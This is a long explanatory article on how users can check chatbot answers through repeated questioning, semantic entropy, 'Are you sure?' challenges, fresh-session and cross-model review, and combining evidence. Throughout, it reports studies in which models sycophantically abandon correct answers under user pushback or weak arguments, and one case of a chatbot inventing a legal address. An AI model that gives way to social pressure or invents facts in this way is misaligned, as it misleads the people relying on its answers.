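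A claim may be missing from the other versions because they cover other things, as when one version describes a person's family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by turning each claim into questions. If the claim is that someone was born in 1936, the question could be "When was this person born?" The model answers without seeing the original claim, and the software checks whether the new answers mean the same as the old one. A user can do this by hand for the few claims that matter most.

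The researchers tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, using three new answers to each question. It detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

To measure disagreement, Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy. The software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates:

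semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. With five answers, the entropy is 0 if they all match and 1.61, the highest possible value, if they all differ. If exactly three match, the agreement share is 0.6 whether or not the other two match each other, but the entropy is 0.67 if they do and 0.95 if they don't. The entropy therefore reflects scatter that the agreement share doesn't, though a user can also see this scatter by looking at the groups.

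### Disagreement as a warning

The check works well on some small models. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model that Apple installs on its devices and opens to app developers. When asked how confident it was, the model nearly always gave a figure close to 99%. Fifteen visible signs of error, such as length and hedging, together hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

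Asking again was much more informative. The table shows the AUROC of each signal, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Signal | Trivia | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers then built a filter that withheld an answer if the five attempts disagreed too much. On 103 trivia questions, accuracy rose from 43% for all answers to 83% for those that passed the filter, but only 28% passed. Those figures imply that about 24 of 44 right answers passed and about 5 of 59 wrong ones did, a likelihood ratio of roughly 6. The filter therefore also withheld nearly half of the right answers.

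The filter also helped with questions that rest on a false assumption, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model gave confident made-up answers to 75% of 76 such questions without the filter and 3% with it. Training wouldn't make any one invented detail more likely than the others, so the inventions tend to differ from one attempt to the next.

Apple's model has only about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the main chatbots. Asking the same question several times probably works best as a check on small models, because more of their errors vary from one answer to the next.

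### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that the check misses. They took a model's wrong answers to trivia and science questions and had the model answer each question 15 more times. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 new answers meant the same thing as the original, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

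For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for telling inconsistent errors from right answers, and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. An error that never varies gets the lowest possible entropy, so it looks at least as reliable as any right answer, and more reliable than the right answers that vary. How often such errors occur matters more. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models grow, repetition can therefore expose a smaller share of the remaining errors.

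Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest that the training data may contain common misconceptions or that later training may introduce biases. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, and they also say that it does not help when a model has learned something false.

Training a model to act as an assistant may make its errors more stable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 22,000 factual questions to compare five open models before and after this training. Wrong answers to which the model assigned an average probability of at least 95% per token rose from 0.2% to 0.5% of all answers before the training to 2.5% to 9.3% after it. When asked the questions behind these errors ten more times, the trained models gave the same wrong answer every time for 68% of them.

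Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before assistant training to 0.51, about chance, after it. Farquhar and colleagues, however, got an average of 0.79 from models that had also had assistant training, so the check can still work on some chatbots. The results depend on which questions the researchers ask, and they differ too much to give one figure for all chatbots.

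### How much matching answers are worth

The largest study of agreement had a discouraging result for hard questions. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Fifty-three students on a graduate computing course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. Many of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

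GPT-4.1 had an agreement share of at least 0.8 on 77% of the science questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those. It was right on 48% of all the questions. Out of 100 questions, about 40 right answers and 37 wrong ones reached the threshold. That is 83% of the 48 right answers and 71% of the 52 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so reaching the threshold would raise a user's confidence in an answer from 70% to only 73%.

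GPT-4.1 mini did better when the students asked it to reason step by step. It was right on 58% of the questions. It reached the threshold on 59% of them, and 28% of those answers were wrong. By the same calculation, 73% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones reached the threshold, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Reaching the threshold would therefore raise confidence in an answer from 70% to 81%. The larger model was no more accurate than the mini version but repeated its answers more often, so its agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was right.

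Each student wrote their own prompts, so the study is also a rough test of rewording. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave every student who asked mostly wrong answers with high agreement, so changing the wording evidently doesn't correct many of these errors.

The students did not record which release of each model they used. The official key may also have wrong answers to a few questions, which would make the models seem less accurate than they are. When Ding repeated part of the comparison with known releases, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini version and the same accuracy.

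Ding also asked Claude Opus 4.7 ten times for an answer to each of 48 science questions from the set. Its answers reached the agreement threshold on 42 questions, and it got 15 of those wrong. It got five of the other six wrong. Six questions are very few, but disagreement seems to have been a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than agreement was of a right one.

Ku's LSAT study shows the same imbalance on questions that were much easier for the models. Ku asked each of the 1,037 questions five times. GPT-5's first answer was right on 97.3% of the questions, and the most common of its five answers was right on 99.0%. All five answers matched on 92.8% of the questions.

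Ku concludes that strong models usually repeat their few errors in all five attempts, so voting cannot correct them. The figures only partly support this. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 wrong first answers, so the five answers cannot all have matched in those cases. Across the six strongest models, most wrong first answers were still wrong after voting, but voting corrected 79 of about 200 and turned 18 right answers into wrong ones.

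These counts also imply that at most 10 of GPT-5's 28 wrong first answers came with five matching answers, while at least 94% of its right first answers did. The next table compares the studies. In it, "agreed" means an agreement share of at least 0.8 for the science questions, five matching answers for the LSAT, and passing the researchers' filter for Apple's model.

| Model and questions | Right answers that agreed | Wrong answers that agreed | Agreement: likelihood ratio for a right answer | Disagreement: times as common for wrong answers |
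|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, hard science | 83% | 71% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with steps, hard science | 73% | 39% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, hard science | 96% | 75% | 1.3 | 7 |
| GPT-5, LSAT | at least 94% | at most 36% | at least 2.6 | at least 11 |
| Apple's model, trivia | 55% | 8% | 6 | 2 |

When either of the two strongest models in the table is right, it almost always repeats the same answer, so disagreement among its answers is a serious warning, but agreement is fairly weak reassurance. Apple's small model often varies its answers even when it is right, so disagreement is a weaker warning and agreement is stronger reassurance.

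Disagreement among repeated answers is a strong warning, but it doesn't always mean that the first answer is wrong. When GPT-5 answered LSAT questions five times each, its answers differed on about 75 questions, and its first answer was still right on at least 47 of them. When a model is usually right, a user who sees disagreement should check the answer before rejecting it.

The LSAT results may overstate the models' ability, because the 1,037 questions were old enough to appear in their training data. But the strong models scored about as well on 77 questions that Ku took from a test published after their training data ended, which makes memorization a less likely explanation.

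### Reasoning models make their errors more alike

GPT-4.1 does not write long reasoning unless asked to, whereas most leading chatbots now use reasoning models. The two kinds of model are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off. The study tested two sizes of the model on five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions, with eight answers to each question.

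Althoubi measured how far errors gather on one value with the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose that three of eight answers are right and the other five are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. Five wrong answers make ten pairs. The three 12s make three matching pairs, so the index is 3/10, or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different. As a formula:

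collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those that give the value a. The table shows the average index for the larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mixed maths problems) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
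| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index also rose on all five sets for the smaller model, so it rose in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are uncertain, and the AMC figures come from very few questions, but a rise in every comparison is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the questions it still gets wrong may be a different, harder group. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left, so reasoning itself seems to lead the model to the same wrong answer more often.

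This should make voting less useful, but reasoning has a second effect that works against it. Voting can only rescue a question on which fewer than half of the answers are right, since otherwise the right answer usually comes first anyway. With reasoning off, 37% of the questions were in this group on average. With it on, 14% were. (The group includes questions with no right answers at all, which voting can't rescue either.)

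On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning models and the other models in the study. The reasoning models had fewer errors to begin with, so their accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others. On questions where most answers were wrong, the right answer was still the most common one 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

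Agreement was still a good signal when reasoning was on. Its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.94 for the larger one, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 with reasoning off. Over the other four sets combined, it was 0.81 and 0.83 with reasoning on, and 0.87 and 0.89 with it off. These figures are much more encouraging than Ding's, probably partly because wrong answers can vary far more on open-ended maths problems than on four-option questions.

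Multiple-choice questions also weaken the check because a model can guess the right answer. A model that guesses will often give different answers when asked again, so its answers can disagree even when the one being checked is right. Althoubi estimates that 53% of the right answers Google's Gemma 3 12B gave on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses. With that many lucky guesses, even a perfect measure of what the model knew could reach an AUROC of only 0.74. Agreement between answers reached 0.61.

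### What people do with several answers

Few people run this check on their own. For *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who used language models, half of them almost daily. All ten said they would never deliberately ask the same question several times and compare the replies, and one called the comparison mentally intensive.

In an earlier session, the researchers asked five other people to answer questions from GPT-3's articles and encouraged them to generate several versions. The participants generated up to five for each question. One said that three matching versions would be enough to trust the model, and that they could not compare more than three. Another complained of having to go back and forth and memorize everything. Most of this work is unnecessary when the questions and answers are short.

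The five also treated the same evidence differently. Two accepted a claim if more versions supported it than contradicted it. One rejected claims that appeared in only a few versions, even if none contradicted them. Another rejected any claim that a version contradicted but ignored omissions. This last rule makes the most sense for long answers, because an omission may only reflect a different choice of topics. But if just one of 20 versions wrongly contradicted a true claim, the rule would reject it.

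Cheng and colleagues then built a tool, also called RELIC, that generates 20 more versions of an answer and marks the claims in the original that they don't support. Ten participants used it to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. When the versions disagreed on a detail, some participants replaced it with something vaguer that all of them supported. Two changed his birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts", because every alternative was a city in that state. One changed "2007" to "2000s". Anyone can do this without the tool to keep the part of an answer that the versions agree on.

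Participants did not always follow the evidence. One kept a claim that Featherstone had succeeded "after much trial and error" because it made sense to them, although no other version contained it. Participants rated the tool's ease of use at 5.7 out of 7, but their confidence while using it at only 4.6. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they corrected more errors than they would have without the tool.

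In a larger experiment, *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more passages that a model had written in answer to a question, so people could see any disagreement without having to look for it. When the passages were inconsistent, people rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better.

Matching answers may be the greater danger for users. In Kim and colleagues' study, some participants felt surer of an answer because ChatGPT repeated it. They had asked again within the same conversation, so the repetition was even weaker evidence than five matching answers from new sessions.

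## Challenging the answer and asking another model

A user can also question a model's answer. The quickest way is to ask "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. The user can instead paste the answer into a fresh session for review, or give it to a different company's model. Each option is more independent of the original answer than the one before. In the same conversation, the model's input includes both its earlier answer and the user's doubt. A fresh session leaves out the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same misconceptions. A different company's model was trained differently, though it may have learned from many of the same texts.

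### Why "Are you sure?" is hard to interpret

When a user types "Are you sure?", the model's only new information is that the user has doubts, unless it runs a search or uses another tool. It may redo the work and find a mistake, or it may drop a correct answer because the user seems to disagree. Researchers call this deference to the user sycophancy.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to training in 2023. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) summarizes their findings that five AI assistants wrongly admitted to mistakes when users pushed back, and that human raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences rewards a model for giving in. The same year, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested bare challenges on ten models and seven tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the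 models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026).

An answer that stays the same after "Are you sure?" is ambiguous too, because models tend to stay with what is already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this with moral questions on which a model's verdict varied between attempts. They put the model's less common verdict into the conversation as its earlier answer, then asked again without expressing any doubt. The model switched about half as often as it would have if it had ignored the earlier answer. When the earlier answer included an explanation, the model switched 37% to 40% as often.

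Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models were both stubborn and oversensitive to criticism. When a model could not see its first answer, advice against that answer affected its final confidence about 2.4 times as much as advice in favour.

### How often a challenge helps

Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 reasoning and maths questions. They then challenged every answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!", starting from the original answer each time. The table shows how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

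| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers repaired | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% (2 of 169) | 23% (7 of 31) | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% (9 of 131) | 14% (10 of 69) | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% (72 of 133) | 9% (6 of 67) | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% (6 of 73) | 9% (12 of 127) | 19% | 14% |

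A user who always accepted GPT-5.2's second answer after asking "Are you sure?" would have gone from 133 right answers to 67. With Gemini 3 Pro, the same habit would have raised the total from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly steady when the user expressed doubt but gave up most of its right answers when the user flatly contradicted it, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. A user who knows how one chatbot reacts therefore can't assume another will react the same way.

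When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini changed wrong answers at least 19 times as often as right ones, though this figure rests on only two right answers that changed. The ratio may be higher, because the table leaves out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. An unchanged answer was much weaker evidence, since about 99% of right answers and up to 77% of wrong ones stayed the same. If exactly 77% of wrong answers stayed the same, an unchanged answer would raise a user's confidence from 70% to 75%.

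The study had no control in which the researchers repeated the question without a challenge, so ordinary variation between attempts may account for some of the changes. That variation could hardly explain the 72 correct answers that GPT-5.2 lost, though, because the model corrected so few wrong ones.

Pushback also did more harm than good in two small models. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model lost 42% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while a Llama model lost 43% and corrected 14%.

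*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), most changes under pressure were from wrong to right, though that count depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Simple objections led to the most corrections, while objections that cited a source most often turned right answers into wrong ones. Once a model changed its answer, it usually kept the new one, so a user can't test the new answer by continuing to argue.

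Asking for a numerical confidence rating instead may not help. Saadat and Nemzer also asked each of four models to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. They took Gemini's total of 13,795, the highest, as a sign of good calibration. But a model with the same 169 right answers would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100% confidence every time, so the total doesn't show that Gemini was less confident when it was wrong.

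### How to word a challenge

Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 short exchanges. They compared each exchange containing a challenge with an identical one without it, to separate the effect of the challenge from ordinary variation. On moral questions, they found almost no relationship between how readily a model switched its answer when a user stated the opposite opinion and how readily it switched when a user only expressed doubt. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38 percentage points, but mild doubt raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

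If a model changes its answer when challenged, that is some evidence that it was uncertain. The effect of a challenge was nearly 40 points larger on questions where the model's repeated answers were closely split than on questions where they all matched. But the repeated answers all matched on most questions, and those questions accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions swayed most. A user can check whether a model's answers are split by repeating the question in fresh sessions, without adding any pressure.

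The moral questions had no official right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 65 points when the user expressed mild doubt. It usually did so by recalculating. Without a challenge, 15% of its second replies showed working. Under most of the polite challenges, at least 70% did, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing new working, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user disagreed.

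A user should therefore look for new working in the second reply and check it. An apology followed by a different number is poor evidence that the new number is better. Detailed working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 an earlier answer containing a full calculation with one error, it was less likely to abandon the wrong result than when it saw only the result. Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, so chatbots that reason before replying may respond differently.

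Users should also avoid suggesting an answer when they object. Gupta and colleagues found that three small open models were 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give an answer if the objection named it. Huang and Zhang found that disagreeing with a model's answer to a yes/no question often pushed it towards "no", even when they reversed the question so that "no" meant the opposite verdict.

The request "Please work this out again from the beginning and show each step" avoids both problems and asks for steps the user can check. However, *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants and found that being ready to accept suggestions did not by itself mean accepting the right ones.

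### Asking for a review in a fresh session

A model reviewing an answer in a fresh session sees that answer and checks it for errors, unlike in the self-consistency check. It doesn't see the rest of the earlier conversation, including anything the user said about what they hoped to hear.

Song compared this with other kinds of review, using 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing part. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions. The table shows six of these conditions, with figures averaged per review.

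| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same conversation, asked to check again | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

Claude found about as many errors in a fresh session as in the original conversation. It made slightly fewer unmatched complaints in the fresh session, but the difference in overall performance could be due to chance. A fresh session may matter less here because the user only asked Claude to find errors, without hinting at any disagreement.

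Asking Claude to check again in the same conversation gave significantly worse results than a fresh session. This is partly due to the scoring. The second request told Claude to focus on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported.

### Bringing in a different model

When a text is reviewed twice, Song's results favour using a different model for each review. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from using different models or from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 texts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference.

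Asking a different model didn't help if that model was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside reviewer, found slightly fewer errors than Claude did. Using more reviewers didn't help much either. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair only raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, so two reviews that find nothing wrong are far from proof that a text is sound. False alarms take up more of the user's time. Across all the outside models' reviews, 771 complaints matched a planted error and 1,988 did not, or about 1.5 and 3.8 per review. Some of the 1,988 may have pointed to real mistakes already in the text, since Song counted only planted ones. Others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, such as claims that a real software feature did not exist.

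The severity labels were little help in distinguishing matched complaints from unmatched ones. Reviewers called 70% of the matched complaints major or critical, compared with 55% of the unmatched ones.

Song also tested the reviewers on 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed. All of the reviewers raised many false alarms, and only 13% to 16% of complaints matched an error in PolitiFact's analysis. A user who accepted every correction would often replace something true.

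The experiment has serious data problems, most of which Song discloses after auditing the records:

- The original output of Claude's reviews no longer exists, only transcribed summaries. Song threw out one set of 30 because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- Software matched complaints to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The error descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, which may have cost Claude some matches.
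- GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working folder. Song found no sign that it had seen the answer key but can't rule it out.
- Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of them. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%.

The first two problems could make the mixed pair's advantage look larger than it is. When Song repeated the comparison on another group's public data, which came from older models, the mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the same model. The evidence for using a second model is promising but too weak for a precise estimate of the benefit.

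### Why different models make the same mistakes

Two models can make the same mistake because they learned the same misconception or because a question misleads both. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. Song reports that on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

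Ding found a similar pattern between companies, on 46 hard science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had all answered several times.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The last column accounts for each model's preference for particular option letters. The result for Opus could be due to chance, and all three results are based on very few questions. Depending on the pair, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models chose the same answer on 48% to 63% of the 46 questions, and between a fifth and just under half of those shared answers were wrong. All four models were wrong on six questions, although the official answers to a few may be wrong.

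Each model also tended to repeat the shared wrong answers when asked the same question again, so a user could ask both models several times and get the same wrong answer almost every time.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer financial questions, mostly from professional exams. The researchers reworded the questions, reordered the options, translated the text and made other changes. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across these versions, like the self-consistent errors that repeated questions fail to expose.

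The two models had 4,264 test items in common. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of them. Both were actually wrong on 282, and consistently wrong on 159 of those. Many of the items were variants of the same question, so the number of separate shared mistakes is smaller than these counts. Some overlap is also inevitable because hard questions are hard for both models, but those are the questions on which a user is most likely to want a second opinion.

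Shared errors may help explain why Yazan and colleagues found no detectable benefit from consulting other AI tools when the first chatbot was wrong.

### Making models argue, and then asking people

Some people have worked out their own versions of these checks. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 accounts, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026, by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Fifteen described comparing several models, including one from a user who made the models "argue with each other" to expose errors and omissions. In about 30 cases, people posted the AI's advice and asked for feedback while they could still act on it.

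Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned checking the advice with another model, an authoritative source or a professional. The true share could be higher, since people may have checked without mentioning it, and Reddit users who write about their cases may not be typical. Errors could have serious consequences. One person nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant after relying on an address that the AI had made up.

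Two models that argue may settle on the wrong answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions and, when a model was right, showed it an argument for a wrong option. The rate at which models abandoned their right answers ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1. On average, one-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones. The models ran with their reasoning modes off. Because the arguments were always for wrong answers, the test can't show how often a good argument corrects a mistake.

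These rates come from arguments that each model had written itself in another session. When the researchers also tried arguments from other models, the result depended much more on which model was being challenged than on which had written the argument. If one model concedes, that may only show that it gives way more easily. It is better to collect each model's answer before showing it the other's. An argument can still be useful afterwards if it produces something the user can check, such as a law that one model cites and the other missed.

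Asking people adds evidence that models may lack, but the choice of forum matters. Owens and colleagues found that posts in technology forums drew 38 responses on average, while posts in legal forums drew 2.5. However, 66% of responses in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the technology forums, where supportive responses outnumbered sceptical ones. For legal advice, two detailed replies from people who know the law are more useful than dozens of encouraging ones, though people who reply in a legal forum may not be qualified.

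### What agreement and disagreement justify

An example shows how shared errors affect a second opinion. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on four questions, and they give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or about one question. If they share many weaknesses, both might be wrong on 12 questions. If they then give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the rate Elliot Kim and colleagues found, they agree on a wrong answer for about seven questions.

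| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Different answers | 34.7 | 20.8 |
| Chance that the first model is right if they agree | 98% | 91% |
| Chance that the first model is right if they differ | 46% | 38% |

Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 12 if the models' errors are independent, but only 2.5 if they share errors. With shared errors, agreement raises confidence from 80% to 91%, so one agreed answer in 11 is wrong. A user who assumed independence would expect only one in 50 to be wrong.

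Agreement between two models, like agreement among one model's repeated answers, deserves more weight on open-ended questions and less when both answers came from the same web page. It also deserves less weight when one model saw the other's answer or when the question involves a popular misconception.

Disagreement remains a strong warning even when models share errors. In the example, it lowers confidence in the first model's answer from 80% to 38%. The second model's answer also has a 38% chance of being right, so the disagreement doesn't justify switching to it. In the remaining 23% of disagreements, both models are wrong. A third model could break the tie, but it may share a mistake with one of the other two. The user should instead find the point on which the answers differ, such as a date, a definition or a step in a calculation, and settle it with a source or by working it out.

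## Combining the checks on one answer

Yazan and colleagues asked participants which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot answered French Guiana, but the correct answer was Suriname. On this question, 38% of participants opened no other page, and participants' average confidence in their answers was 7.6 out of 10. The ranking behind the correct answer changed after the experiment ended, and Guyana came first from 29 November 2025.

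### Checking the forest answer

Suppose the chatbot gives this answer, which is made up for illustration:

French Guiana has the most forest per person of any country. Forest covers about 97% of its land, and there are about 27 hectares for each inhabitant.

Suppose it also links to a real page, Statista's *Countries and territories with the largest forest area*. A user who opens the link will find the 97%, but the page ranks places by the share of their land that is forested and gives no per-person figures. A careful reader might also notice that the title mentions territories, although the text calls French Guiana a country.

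The user could next ask for the calculation. French Guiana had 79,960 square kilometres of forest in 2022 and 298,554 inhabitants in January 2026. There are 100 hectares in a square kilometre, so:

7,996,000 hectares ÷ 298,554 people = 26.8 hectares per person

The arithmetic is correct, and French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname or Guyana. According to Careers News' *Countries With the Most Forest Area per Capita*, Suriname and Guyana have roughly 40 to 45 times the world average of 0.54 hectares per person, or about 22 to 24 hectares. The mistake is including French Guiana among the candidates, because it is an overseas region of France. You can find this mistake by looking up French Guiana, but not by checking the division.

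Yazan and colleagues noticed that the AI summaries in search engines tended to name Canada or Russia, and seeing the calculation would help more with these wrong answers. Both countries have vast forests but also many people. Canada's 3.47 million square kilometres of forest, divided among about 40 million people, come to less than 9 hectares each.

Once the user has ruled out French Guiana, they need to know which data a page uses. *Hot countries Compared by Environment > Forest area* gives 32.9 hectares per person for Suriname and 20.1 for Guyana, but those figures are from 2005. In the 2022 data, Guyana has 1.21 times as much forest as Suriname, so it ranks first in forest per person only if its population is less than 1.21 times Suriname's. Two pages that use different population estimates could rank the countries differently even if the arithmetic on both is correct.

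Forest figures also change when countries revise them. Forest covers 93.5% of Guyana's land in the 2022 data but 87.1% in the 2024 World Bank data on LumiStats' *Forest Area by Country*. Revised data are a more likely explanation for the drop than two years of felling. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO, 2025) published a new forest assessment shortly before Guyana moved into first place, though the assessment may not have caused the change. FAO warns against comparing data from different assessments. Its latest assessment covers 236 "countries and areas", which helps explain why territories appear beside countries in many rankings.

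Finally, the user could repeat the question in five fresh sessions. Suppose the chatbot answers French Guiana three times and Suriname twice. The agreement share is 0.6, and the user now knows to look up what separates the two places. If all five answers are French Guiana, the user gets no warning if that answer is wrong.

After these checks, the user could reasonably conclude that the answer is Suriname or Guyana, depending on the data, and that French Guiana ranks higher only if territories count.

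### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the user was 70% confident in the chatbot's answer before checking. High agreement among repeated answers would raise that to 73% for GPT-4.1 and 81% for GPT-4.1 mini, based on likelihood ratios of about 1.2 and 1.9 from Ding's study of hard science questions.

The ratios from successful checks can be multiplied together only if the checks are independent. Suppose the user finds a page that agrees with the chatbot, and that such pages exist for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2. Five repeated answers then agree, with a ratio of 1.9, and so does a second chatbot, with a ratio of 2.5. The table shows the user's confidence if these checks are independent, and if both chatbots repeat whatever the page contains.

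| Checks passed so far | Independent checks | Everything follows one page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| A page agrees | 82% | 82% |
| Five repeated answers also agree | 90% | 82% |
| A second chatbot also agrees | 96% | 82% |

Counting the answers shows why the last column stops rising. Out of 100 answers, the page supports 56 of the 70 right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. If both chatbots copy the page, all 68 also pass the other two checks, so the share that is right stays at 56 out of 68, or 82%. A user who multiplied all three ratios would expect about one in 23 of these answers to be wrong, but more than one in six are.

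Most cases fall between these extremes. As with Goldman's two sources, the second check's ratio must be based on its pass rates among answers that have already passed the first. For example, the second chatbot might agree with 95% of the right answers that the page supports and 80% of the wrong ones. The chatbot's ratio is only 1.19, so its agreement raises confidence from 82% to 85%. Nobody knows these rates for an ordinary question, but the user can still ask whether a check would have passed even if the page were wrong.

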